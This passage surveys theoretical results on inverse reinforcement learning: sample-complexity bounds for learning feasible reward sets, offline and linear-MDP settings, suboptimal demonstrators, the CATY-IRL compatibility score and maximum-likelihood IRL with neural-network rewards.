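The distance must account for both incompatible rewards in the estimate and compatible rewards missing from it. An estimate that contains only the zero reward has no incompatible rewards, but the true set also contains the reward equal to 1 everywhere, so the distance is 1. An estimate that contains every possible reward leaves out no compatible reward, but it includes rewards that contradict the expert's behaviour.

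An algorithm meets the accuracy requirement if the Hausdorff distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. When the distance is this small, the estimated set contains a reward within ε of the expert's, although the guarantee provides no way to identify it. A policy that is optimal for that reward loses at most order Hε under the expert's reward.

### A lower bound and the algorithm that meets it

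In this setting the learner has a simulator, and each sample shows a next state and an action by the expert. Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that always meets the requirement must, on some problem, use an average number of samples of at least order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

The theorem assumes at least nine states, two actions and 12 steps, and δ of at most 1/32. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. The bound holds even when the learner already knows the expert's policy, so it is a bound on the number of environment samples rather than demonstrations.

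With S = 100, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 4 billion samples. Ten times as many states would require about a hundred times as many samples, so recovering the full feasible set is unrealistic in large state spaces. These values of H and δ fall just outside the theorem's conditions, but using H = 12 and δ = 0.03 only raises the figure to about 7 billion.

The constants change the picture more. With them included, the proven minimum at H = 12 is about 1.5 million samples.

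A simple algorithm achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. In each round it draws one sample for every combination of state, action and step. It stops once a confidence bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities is small enough, then returns the feasible set for the estimated environment. In the same example, its sample bound is about 600 billion, or 400,000 times the proven minimum. The theory therefore establishes how the number of samples needed grows, but leaves the number itself uncertain within that range.

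Good transition estimates are enough because replacing P with the estimate in any feasible reward, while keeping its V and g, changes the reward only slightly. Since V is at most H in size, each entry changes by at most ρ, which is H times the sum of the absolute errors in one row of transition probabilities. The new reward may fall slightly outside the range from −1 to 1, but dividing it by 1 + ρ brings it back. The total change is then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

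### Where the extra factor of S comes from

For a single known V, the learner needs only the average of V over the next state, one number for each state, action and step. But the feasible set contains rewards for a vast range of functions V, so the estimate has to be accurate even for the V that makes its error largest.

Suppose an action leads to 100 next states with equal probability, and the learner has 10,000 samples of it. If we choose V before seeing the data, setting it to 1 in half of the next states and −1 in the others, the estimated average of V is typically off by about 0.008. If we choose V after seeing the data, we can set it to 1 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, which raises the error to about 0.08. Reducing the error to 0.008 again takes 100 times as many samples, which is one factor of S, the number of states.

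The lower bound uses the same idea. The expert's action leads to all the next states with equal probability, while each alternative makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with S. For each pattern, some reward would make the alternative better than the expert's action, and the learner has to exclude that reward. Identifying the pattern requires an amount of information proportional to S, and each sample provides very little.

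Earlier analyses from 2021 and 2022 had no such factor, because they compared the estimated set with one reference reward at a time. Metelli and colleagues also note that the same two terms, log(1/δ) and S, appear in reward-free exploration, where a learner collects data before it is given the reward. The learner therefore needs the extra samples to prepare for every reward at once, whether or not it observes an expert.

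### Finding one reward instead of all

If the reward may depend on the action, the learner can find one that fits without any environment data, by assigning a reward of 1 to each of the expert's actions and 0 to all others. The task is harder when the reward may depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's linear programme.

A state-only reward is a linear reward with one feature per state, and Metelli and colleagues show that this restriction can make the feasible set unstable. Suppose one action leads to state G with probability 0.501 and otherwise to state B, while another leads to each with probability 0.5. If the expert chooses the first action, G must be worth at least as much as B. But if the learner estimates the probability of 0.501 as 0.499, it concludes that B is worth at least as much as G. The true set contains the reward of 1 in G and −1 in B, but the nearest reward in the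 estimated set is zero in both states, at a distance of 1. Letting the reward depend on the action avoids this jump, because a small extra reward for the expert's action can offset a small error in the probabilities.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by assuming a margin. For each state and each action the expert rejects, let F be the corresponding row of (P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹ from Ng and Russell's inequalities, so that the expert is optimal if F · R ≥ 0 for every F. Constant rewards always satisfy this. Apart from those, there are three possibilities:

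- No reward makes the expert optimal.
- Some rewards do, but each leaves the expert's action tied with another somewhere.
- Some reward makes the expert's action strictly better everywhere.

When ties are unavoidable, a small estimation error can turn the problem into either of the other two kinds, so no finite amount of data guarantees a correct answer. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that some reward R*, whose entries have absolute values that sum to 1, satisfies F · R* ≥ β > 0 for every F.

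The method minimises the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to F̂ · R ≥ 1 for every estimated row F̂. This is a support vector machine, a standard method for separating points with a hyperplane, and the 1 on the right-hand side rules out constant rewards. Suppose every entry of F̂ is within β/2 of its true value. Then a scaled-up R* satisfies the constraints, and its absolute values sum to at most 2/β. The solution has the smallest such sum, so its sum is also at most 2/β. Replacing F̂ with F therefore changes F̂ · R by at most (β/2)(2/β) = 1, so F · R ≥ 0 and the reward makes the expert optimal in the true environment.

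The theorem requires a number of samples of at least

64/(αβ²) · [(1 + (S − 1)γ)/(1 − γ)²]² · log(4SA/δ),

where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state one step after the start. Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order S² log(SA) for a fixed margin. But the S probabilities sum to 1, so α is at most 1/S and the bound grows at least as fast as S³. In experiments with five and seven states and γ = 0.1, the method found a valid reward in almost all of 30 random problems once the sample size passed the predicted order. Ng and Russell's linear programme did much worse on the same data.

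In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same two researchers construct a family of problems with two actions and a large number S of states. On this family, any method that sees fewer than order S log S transitions fails at least half the time. With their constants, this threshold is only about 47 transitions for 100 states. The margin β in these problems is so small that 1/β² is about 2S³, which makes the 2019 upper bound at least of order S⁶ log S, far above the lower bound.

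These numbers can't be compared with the 4 billion above, because the goals differ. Komanduru and Honorio want one state-only reward that makes the expert exactly optimal, and that reward may be far from the expert's own. The amount of data they need depends on how clearly the expert's actions beat the alternatives. Metelli and colleagues want to approximate every feasible reward closely, including those under which the expert barely prefers one action to another.

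### Learning the set without a simulator

Few real environments let a learner test any action in any state. Zhao and colleagues replace the simulator with a fixed log or with exploration. They treat the formula for r above as a mapping from each pair (V, g) to a reward, and compare the true and estimated rewards for the same pair. They measure the error in the value of a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits, rather than the largest error in any entry, so unreachable states have no effect.

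Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for a fixed log estimates P from counts, inserts the estimate into the formula and subtracts a penalty. The penalty is large for actions that are rare in the log and shrinks with more examples. This approach is called pessimism. Wu and colleagues apply it to the planner in the methods of the previous section, while Zhao and colleagues apply it to the reward itself. Without the penalty, the estimated reward for an action absent from the log could be far too high, and a planner would then choose that action.

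With high probability, the penalty makes every estimated reward r̂ at most the true reward r. Let π be optimal under r, and let π̂ be optimal under r̂. If the value of π under the two rewards differs by at most ε, then

value of π̂ under r ≥ value of π̂ under r̂ ≥ value of π under r̂ ≥ value of π under r − ε.

The learner therefore has to estimate the reward accurately only in states that a good policy visits. In other states, the estimate only has to avoid being too high.

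The number of episodes depends on coverage, which Zhao and colleagues measure with C*. They define C* as an average, over states and steps, of how much more often the policy of interest takes each action than the log does. C* is at most 1 if the log consists of a deterministic expert's trajectories and the policy of interest is the expert's. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

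| Access to the environment | What has to be accurate | Enough data | Necessary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator (Metelli and colleagues) | Every entry of the reward | H³S²A/ε² samples | H³S²A/ε² samples |
| Fixed log (Zhao and colleagues) | The value of one policy | H⁴S²C*/ε² episodes | H²SC* · min(S, A)/ε² episodes |
| Exploration (Zhao and colleagues) | The value of every policy | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes | H³SA · min(S, A)/ε² episodes |

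Both of Zhao and colleagues' algorithms also run in polynomial time. The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with the number of states, S, only when there are at least as many actions as states, which is rare. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the two bounds for a fixed log differ by a factor of 2,500.

One factor of S in their upper bounds comes from covering every possible V. If only 1,000 pairs (V, g) matter, that factor becomes log 1,000, or about 7. The factor also shrinks if the functions V lie in a low-dimensional space, so some linear structure lowers the bounds even when the states are few.

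The exploring learner first finds policies that cover the whole environment, then uses them to collect a log and applies the pessimistic algorithm to it. The theorem holds only for ε of at most 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶), which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ in the example. When less accuracy is needed, the learner can still run the algorithm with ε at this limit, so a polynomial number of episodes is enough, but in the example that number exceeds 10⁵⁷.

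### What a log cannot settle

Zhao and colleagues keep the original definition of the feasible set, which requires the expert to be optimal in every state. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, object that a log may contain no information about what the expert would do in states it never reaches. They count a reward as feasible if the expert's policy earns the highest possible total from the start, so the expert's actions matter only in the states it visits.

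Checking whether the expert's action is best still requires knowing where the other actions lead, and the log may not contain that information. For example, if the expert always turns left and reaches state X, the log has no right turns, and a right turn could lead to X or to another state, Y.

- A reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y makes the expert optimal wherever a right turn leads.
- A reward of 0 in X and 1 in Y makes the expert optimal only if a right turn never leads to Y.
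- A reward of −1 for turning left and 0 for everything else makes the expert suboptimal in any case.

More data from the same source cannot settle the middle case, so Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit the expert in every environment consistent with the log, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit in at least one. The true set lies between them, and no method can learn tighter bounds from the same two policies. If the log covers everything, the three sets coincide.

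According to the main theorem of *Offline Inverse RL*, the number of demonstrations needed from a deterministic expert does not depend on ε, because one visit to a state shows what the expert does there. If the rarest state appears in 1% of the expert's trajectories, about 300 demonstrations are enough at δ = 0.05, up to logarithmic factors. The separate log of how the environment responds has to grow as 1/ε² and, in the worst case, with S²A.

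The set of compatible rewards is infinite, so the algorithm tests candidate rewards instead of listing them all. For each one, it computes the highest and lowest Q-values that each action could have across all environments consistent with the log. One test takes on the order of HS²A steps, or about 400,000 in the running example.

Estimation errors can still cause a reward to be wrongly classified as feasible or infeasible. A second algorithm, PIRLO, accounts for these errors by considering all transition probabilities within a margin of error. With high probability, one of its sets contains only feasible rewards and the other contains all of them, even when data are scarce. This guarantee comes with a larger sample complexity.

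If the only data are a deterministic expert's own trajectories, every alternative action is like the right turn in the example. Zhao and colleagues' theorem covers exactly such data, but it is consistent with this limit because in that case it measures error only along the expert's path. It guarantees a reward that is accurate on that path and pessimistic elsewhere, which is enough for imitation but does not show how the expert values the alternatives.

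### Choosing from the set

An agent needs a single policy to act in a new environment, but different feasible rewards may have different optimal policies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing methods by how they handle this. Some take any feasible reward and hope it is the right one. Others minimise the worst loss over the set, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Minimising the average loss over the set is a compromise, and it is easy to carry out because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the one optimal for the average reward, or centroid.

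The average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen any data. They instead spread the weight evenly over rewards whose value functions and shortfalls stay within fixed limits, which makes every deterministic policy equally probable in the original environment.

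Positive and negative values of V then cancel out in the centroid, leaving only the shortfalls, whose average is the same for every action the expert rejects. After rescaling, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other. In states the expert never visits, it assigns 1/A to every action. For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, the same cancellation leaves the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the reward that a cloned policy provides in the first section.

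Estimating these centroids requires no environment data. If a deterministic expert visits 100 states, the rarest in 1% of trajectories, about 760 demonstrations are enough to determine the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. Each demonstration must have at least as many steps as there are states. A soft-optimal expert requires more demonstrations because the learner has to estimate action probabilities. With four actions, each with a probability of at least 5%, the bound for an accuracy of 0.1 is about 340 million demonstrations.

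Planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward, but planning with it in a new environment may not. In the two-state machine, the centroid for an exactly optimal expert is r′ divided by 0.9. An agent that plans with this reward on the rewired machine repeats the expert's original actions and, if the true reward is r, incurs the loss described in the first section.

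Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. When they reversed the direction of every movement in a 10 × 10 grid, the agent still mostly repeated the expert's actions. Repeating them is right if the expert cares about the actions themselves, but not if the expert cares about where they lead. The equal weighting also applies only to the original environment and may not hold in the new one.

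### Experts who are not optimal

The results so far assume that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or soft-optimal with known randomness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) keeps one optimal expert and adds others whose performance falls short by a known amount. Their behaviour can shrink the feasible set considerably, since a reward must also be consistent with the weaker experts' results. But estimating the smaller set is statistically harder. Uniform sampling is the best strategy if the weaker experts perform nearly as well as the optimal one.

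*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) drops the requirement for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has a declared level εₖ, which limits how far its discounted average reward falls below the best achievable. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes the scale of the levels. A reward is feasible if no demonstrator falls short by more than its declared level.

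Each demonstrator adds one linear constraint, so a linear programme can search the set of compatible rewards. The programme uses an auxiliary function v that satisfies v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γPv(s, a) for every state s and action a, which makes v at least as large as the optimal value function. For each demonstrator, the average of v over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ, may exceed the demonstrator's average reward by at most εₖ. Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set, and it is guaranteed to shrink the set if the new demonstrator has a low enough declared level and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no other demonstrator visited.

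Kim and colleagues measure success by the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward left in the set. They prove that the gap is small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost like the optimal policy and has a low declared level. A second theorem instead requires that every reward with a large shortfall violate at least one demonstrator's constraint, and no demonstrator has to be close to optimal.

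That condition is more restrictive than it sounds, because the gap has a lower bound. Suppose we start from the uniform reward, under which all policies are equally good, and gradually move weight onto an action that the optimal policy never takes. That policy now falls short, and no demonstrator falls further short. The constraints therefore cannot exclude the new reward until the policy's shortfall exceeds the smallest declared level. Unless no policy could take that action often enough to matter, the gap is at least as large as this smallest level, however many demonstrators there are.

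The experiments did better than this floor because they tested one selected reward, not the worst in the set. The selection rule picks the feasible reward that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. In a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and every declared level was 0.1. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the selected reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The shortfall for a maximum entropy method stayed near 0.55 because the method treated the demonstrators' frequent detours as preferred behaviour.

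A version with neural networks gave a similar result for a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, and 64% of the time with only one.

In practice, the declared levels may be the hardest input to obtain. A level that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high excludes very little. When nobody knows the levels, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

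## Large state spaces with linear dynamics

The tabular bounds in the previous section are of little use for a robot whose camera images and joint angles produce billions of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem. Theorists often address it first in the linear MDP, where the transition probabilities and the reward are both linear in d known features φ(s, a).

In a linear MDP, the average of any function V over the next state, written PV(s, a), equals φ(s, a) · w for some vector w of d numbers. A learner can estimate w by least-squares regression on transitions from anywhere in the environment, then predict PV in states it has never visited. Since Q-functions are linear in φ too, the learner fits only d numbers at each time step, however many states there are.

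Experience in one state also reduces uncertainty about others. Let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the actions tried so far at a given step. The learner's uncertainty about an action is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). If each action has a single nonzero feature, equal to 1, this expression equals 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried any action with that feature. After 99 tries, in any combination of states, it equals 0.1.

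The assumption is demanding because it limits the matrix of transition probabilities to rank at most d. The tree from the section on planning, which made standard IRL slow, has 1,048,576 leaves and would need at least that many features.

### Exploring before the reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the reward-free setting mentioned in the previous section. After exploring, the learner must be able to find a policy within ε of optimal for any reward it is given. For S states, A actions and H steps, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. A later algorithm, RF-Express, needs H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε², up to logarithmic factors. A learner that knows the reward in advance can find such a policy with H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, so preparing for every reward increases the number of episodes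 by up to a factor of S.

In linear MDPs, exploring without knowing the reward takes no more episodes in the worst case than learning with a known reward, except possibly for factors of H. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives a computationally efficient algorithm that explores for every linear reward in about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes. It also proves that even a learner who knows the reward from the start needs at least on the order of d² episodes in the worst case.

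### One unseen state can change the whole set

This efficiency does not extend to learning the feasible reward set. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrations needed can still grow in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask what the expert does in any state.

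Suppose each episode has one step and starts in one of S states at random. The expert has two actions, and the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert takes the first action in every state, its behavior is optimal for any weight θ from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others require θ ≥ 0, so θ must be 0. The Hausdorff distance between the two feasible sets is 1.

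A learner that has queried every state but one cannot determine which set is correct. Picking the states at random hardly helps, because a learner allowed a 5% chance of error must still query roughly 95% of them.

In this example, the expert with one exceptional state is indifferent between all policies, since only the zero reward makes its policy optimal. The difficulty remains even when both experts have strict preferences. Suppose the states are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The first action has features (1, x, y), where (x, y) is the state's position, and the second has features (0, 0, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) make the first action strictly better everywhere. For a chosen state at (x₀, y₀), the weights (1, −cx₀, −cy₀), with c slightly above 1, make the second action strictly better in that state alone. The learner still has to ask about nearly every state.

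Lazzati and colleagues also tried smoothness assumptions. Requiring nearby states to have similar features does not help, since all states in the one-feature example already have the same features. It does help if the features of the expert's chosen action change gradually from state to state, because asking what the expert does in one state then reveals what it does nearby. Suppose these features change no faster than the state does, and the features of different actions are always more than 0.1 apart. If the states are points on a line of length 1, asking about ten evenly spaced states reveals the whole policy. In a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, with distance measured along the coordinate that differs most, the same method takes a million questions.

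### When the learner knows the expert's policy

The picture changes if the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states the expert visits. Lazzati and colleagues prove that it can then learn the feasible set from about

H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

episodes of exploration, whatever the number of states. The method explores without a reward, estimates the transition probabilities by least squares, and takes the feasible set for the estimated environment.

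The difficulty therefore comes from the expert's policy. With linear structure, the learner can generalise about the environment from one state to another, but it cannot infer exactly what the expert does in a state it has not seen. The one-feature example has no dynamics to learn.

### Scoring a reward instead of listing the set

In the one-feature example, an expert with a single exceptional state falls only 1/S short of optimal under θ = 1. With a million states, that is a loss of one millionth, yet it is enough to exclude the reward from the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score,

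C(r) = (best achievable value under r) − (expert's value under r).

This score is called "(non)compatibility" because a higher score means a worse fit. Rewards in the feasible set score zero. The score equals the min-max loss without its entropy term, but here the learner reports it for any proposed reward instead of searching for the reward that minimises it.

They illustrate the score with an expert who chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bowl of soup. The expert slightly prefers the muffin to the cake and hates the soup. The table shows the true reward and three alternatives from the paper, with the zero reward added in the last row. The last two columns show what an agent would choose under each reward and how much it would lose under the true reward.

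| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score | Agent's choice | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | Muffin | 0 |
| Muffin and cake swapped | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake | 0.01 |
| Soup best, the others equally bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Soup | 2 |
| Soup best, muffin close behind | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup | 2 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any | Up to 2 |

The feasible set excludes the second, third and fourth rewards alike. The score can separate the second from the third but not from the fourth, because the expert always eats the muffin, which doesn't show how the cake compares with the soup. Lazzati and colleagues accept this limit, which the feasible set shares.

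The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the third reward by 200 lowers its score from 2 to 0.01, although it still ranks the soup first. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) considers using the ratio of the expert's value to the best value. The ratio does not depend on scale, but adding a constant to the reward changes it. The paper keeps the difference between the two values, partly because it is easier to analyse. Scores are therefore easiest to interpret when all the proposed rewards have a similar range.

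### CATY-IRL step by step

The algorithm CATY-IRL (from "compatibility") estimates this score and uses it to accept or reject proposed rewards.

1. It explores the environment without a reward. In a linear MDP, it uses the algorithm of Wagenmaker and colleagues, and in a tabular MDP it usually uses RF-Express.
2. Given a proposed reward, it plans with the exploration data and estimates the best achievable value. This step needs no further contact with the environment.
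3. It estimates the expert's value by averaging the proposed reward's total over the demonstrations. If the reward is linear, the expert's average features at each step are enough.
4. It subtracts the second value from the first and accepts the reward if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

If each value is accurate to within ε/2, the score is accurate to within ε. With a threshold of ε, the algorithm then accepts every reward in the feasible set and no reward whose true score exceeds 2ε. With a higher threshold, it wrongly rejects fewer rewards but accepts more poor ones.

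The algorithm does not require the expert's action in each state. Each state is weighted in the average by how often the expert visits it, so missing a rare exceptional state hardly changes the score.

The table gives the bounds, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 at each step. The example has H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, with ten features, four actions and a million states.

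| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes | Example: demonstrations | Example: episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, one reward | H² log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | 300 | 12 billion |
| Tabular, every reward | H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 12 billion | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Tabular, every linear reward | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² | 30,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Linear MDP, every linear reward | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 30,000 | 13 million |

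A linear reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but the amount of exploration falls only when the dynamics are linear too. When both are linear, neither amount depends on the number of states.

Few demonstrations are needed for a single reward because the learner only has to estimate one average. Hoeffding's inequality, constants included, gives about 3,500 for the example, regardless of the environment. The extra factors appear when the proof has to control the error for every reward at once.

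If there are only a few rewards to test in a tabular MDP, CATY-IRL explores separately for each one. Based on the bounds, this approach is better for up to about 17 rewards when there are 100 states and δ = 0.05.

Since the exploration step does not use the demonstrations, the data it collects can also be used for ordinary reinforcement learning or for judging a different expert. The algorithm is computationally efficient in linear MDPs. Neither paper tests it experimentally, and Lazzati and colleagues say the assumptions of linear MDPs are too strong to apply consistently to real problems.

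### How much of the cost is unavoidable

For tabular MDPs, Lazzati and colleagues prove lower bounds on the exploration needed, both for one reward and for every reward, that match the bounds in the table. Without further structure in the environment, the exploration needed therefore still depends on the number of states, even when the target is the score instead of the feasible set.

A lower bound for linear MDPs was reported missing in 2024, and none appears to have been published since. The tabular lower bound gives a partial answer, because a tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA. With two actions, the lower bound for judging every reward is of order H³d²/ε². A learner that has to judge every linear reward therefore cannot avoid the factor d² in general, and the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most about H².

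For a single reward, the same substitution gives a lower bound of only H³d log(1/δ)/ε². Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that a factor of d² is unavoidable here too, because it is unavoidable in ordinary reinforcement learning. This does not follow directly, because the bound of Wagenmaker and colleagues is for finding a good policy, whereas CATY-IRL needs only the value of the best policy, which might be easier to estimate.

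The feasible set is no easier to learn in any broader class of environments that contains linear MDPs, because the lower bound on demonstrations still applies. The 2025 paper also sketches a proof for linear mixture MDPs, whose transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known models with unknown weights.

Results for the score are more promising. Lazzati and colleagues show that CATY-IRL works in any class of environments where reward-free exploration is feasible and a reasonable number of demonstrations gives an accurate estimate of the expert's value under all the proposed rewards.

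Linear mixture MDPs seem to meet the first condition. *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021) proves that exploration in these MDPs takes at least on the order of d²H³/ε² episodes and gives an algorithm that matches this bound. The second condition fails for arbitrary rewards, because the bound on demonstrations then grows with SA again, but it holds for a short list of rewards. The 2025 paper does not work out this case and leaves general function approximation to future work.

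### Experts who fall short of optimal

The 2025 paper extends the score to an expert whose shortfall under the true reward lies in a known range from L to U. The score of a proposed reward is the distance from the expert's shortfall under that reward to this range. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, a reward scores zero when the expert falls short by 0.3 under it, and 0.2 when the expert falls short by 0.7.

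A reward can also be rejected because the expert performs too well under it. Under the zero reward, the expert's shortfall is zero, so the score is 0.1, and a threshold below 0.1 rejects that reward. Knowing that the expert is at least somewhat suboptimal therefore rules out the most trivial explanation of its behaviour. CATY-IRL needs no more data than before, since it estimates the same two values and changes only the final comparison.

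The paper also extends the lower bound for the feasible set to such experts, but this version is weaker than it looks. In the one-feature example with L = 0, U = 0.1 and a million states, an expert who always takes the first action allows weights from −0.1 to 1. One exceptional state moves the lower end of this range by only about 0.0000001. The proof that the learner must ask about every state therefore applies only when the required accuracy is finer than that.

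Kim and colleagues, whose method combines several imperfect demonstrators, also use upper limits on the shortfall. Their linear programme has one variable for each state-action pair and one for each state, so it does not scale to large state spaces. Their neural-network version can scale, but they do not prove that it converges.

### Working from a fixed log

CATY-IRL's first step requires exploration, which may be unsafe with a helicopter or a car. If the learner has only a fixed log, the score may be impossible to determine, however long the log is. In the previous section's example of an expert who always turns left, a reward function that assigns 0 to X and 1 to Y has a score of 0 if a right turn leads to X and a score of 1 if it leads to Y.

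Lazzati and colleagues therefore compute two scores, the lowest and the highest consistent with the log. Their algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the expert's value from the demonstrations as before. Like the test in the previous section, it also computes the lowest and highest optimal values consistent with the log, by assuming that actions missing from the log lead to the worst or the best possible next state. The two scores are these optimal values minus the expert's value. Rewards whose higher score is zero form the sub-feasible set of the previous section, and those whose lower score is zero form the super-feasible set.

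If the only data are a deterministic expert's own trajectories, the higher score is zero only for reward functions that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in every state the expert visits. Such a reward function cannot represent an expert who accepts less reward now to gain more later. A threshold above zero admits some reward functions that can, but it also allows a larger error.

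The guarantee covers only tabular MDPs. Judging one reward requires a log with on the order of H⁵/(ε²d_min) episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where d_min is the smallest positive probability that the log's policy reaches any state-action pair at a given step. If the log covers four actions in each of a million states at some step, d_min is at most one in four million, and the example above would require at least 400 billion episodes. A version for linear MDPs would have to measure coverage by features rather than individual states, and the 2025 paper leaves this open.

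### What an accepted reward is worth

Judging a proposed reward is easier than finding one, but someone has to supply the candidates. For example, an engineer might write a reward for a driving system and check it against the behaviour of skilled drivers. A high score shows that the drivers do not come close to maximising that reward, while a low score shows only that the reward has not been ruled out.

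An agent that plans with an accepted reward may therefore do badly, as the soup example shows. Requiring a score of exactly zero does not help, since several policies may be optimal under such a reward and only one of them may be the expert's. Even if the expert's policy is the only optimal one, a planner usually finds only a nearly optimal policy, which may be very different from the expert's.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always find a single reward that gives every policy nearly the same value as the true reward, even when given the exact environment and expert policy. The expert's behaviour is consistent with a value of either 0 or H for a policy that visits only states the expert avoids, so any single reward can misstate that policy's value by at least H/2.

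They also give a condition under which a reward is safe to use in the original environment: every nearly optimal policy under it must visit states and actions about as often as the expert does. The score does not measure whether a reward meets this condition.

Demonstrations from several environments make the test stricter. The 2025 paper suggests scoring a reward in each environment and keeping the highest score. Suppose the expert in the two-state machine from the first section is exactly optimal for r, the reward for being in B. The shaped reward r′ scores 0 on the original machine. On the rewired machine, starting from B, the expert presses at every step and earns 0 under r′. The best policy for r′ earns 9, so r′ scores 9 and fails the test.

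## Neural network rewards trained by maximum likelihood

The guarantees in the previous section depend on features that someone chose in advance. If nobody knows which features matter, a learner can use a neural network, whose weights θ determine a reward r(s, a; θ) for every state-action pair. The convexity argument for linear rewards no longer holds, so an algorithm may converge to a poor reward even if planning requires no computation.

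### Two levels and one gradient

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the task as a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses θ to maximise the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions,

ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)].

The lower level defines π_θ as the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(·; θ). Evaluating ℓ at a new θ requires solving the lower level again, which creates the nested loop.

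The earlier formula relating the likelihood to the min-max loss does not require a linear reward. With a discount and unlimited demonstrations, it becomes

ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

Here V_θ(s₀) is the best achievable total of reward and entropy. Changing θ affects it directly through the reward and indirectly through the policy's response. The indirect effect is zero to first order, because π_θ is already the best policy. Therefore

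∇ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E_π_θ[Σ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)].

A step along this gradient raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the learner, and lowers it where the learner goes more often. For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector φ, so the gradient is the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature totals, which the earlier methods use.

With finite data and random transitions, this formula gives the gradient of the min-max objective instead, so an algorithm that follows it performs min-max IRL.

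### One policy update for each reward update

Zeng and colleagues avoid the nested loop by alternating single updates of the policy and the reward. In each round, their algorithm computes the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward and makes the new policy proportional to exp(Q). It then samples one expert trajectory from the data and one trajectory from the new policy, and moves the reward parameters θ by a step size α times the difference between the trajectories' summed reward gradients.

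The new policy is not yet soft-optimal for the current reward, so the estimated gradient is biased. The bias stays small if the reward changes slowly. With a fixed reward, each policy update shrinks the gap between the current Q-function and the best one by a factor of γ. If each reward update changes the best Q-values by at most c, the proof shows that the new gap is at most γ times the previous one plus 2c, so it settles at or below 2c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.01, that limit is 0.2.

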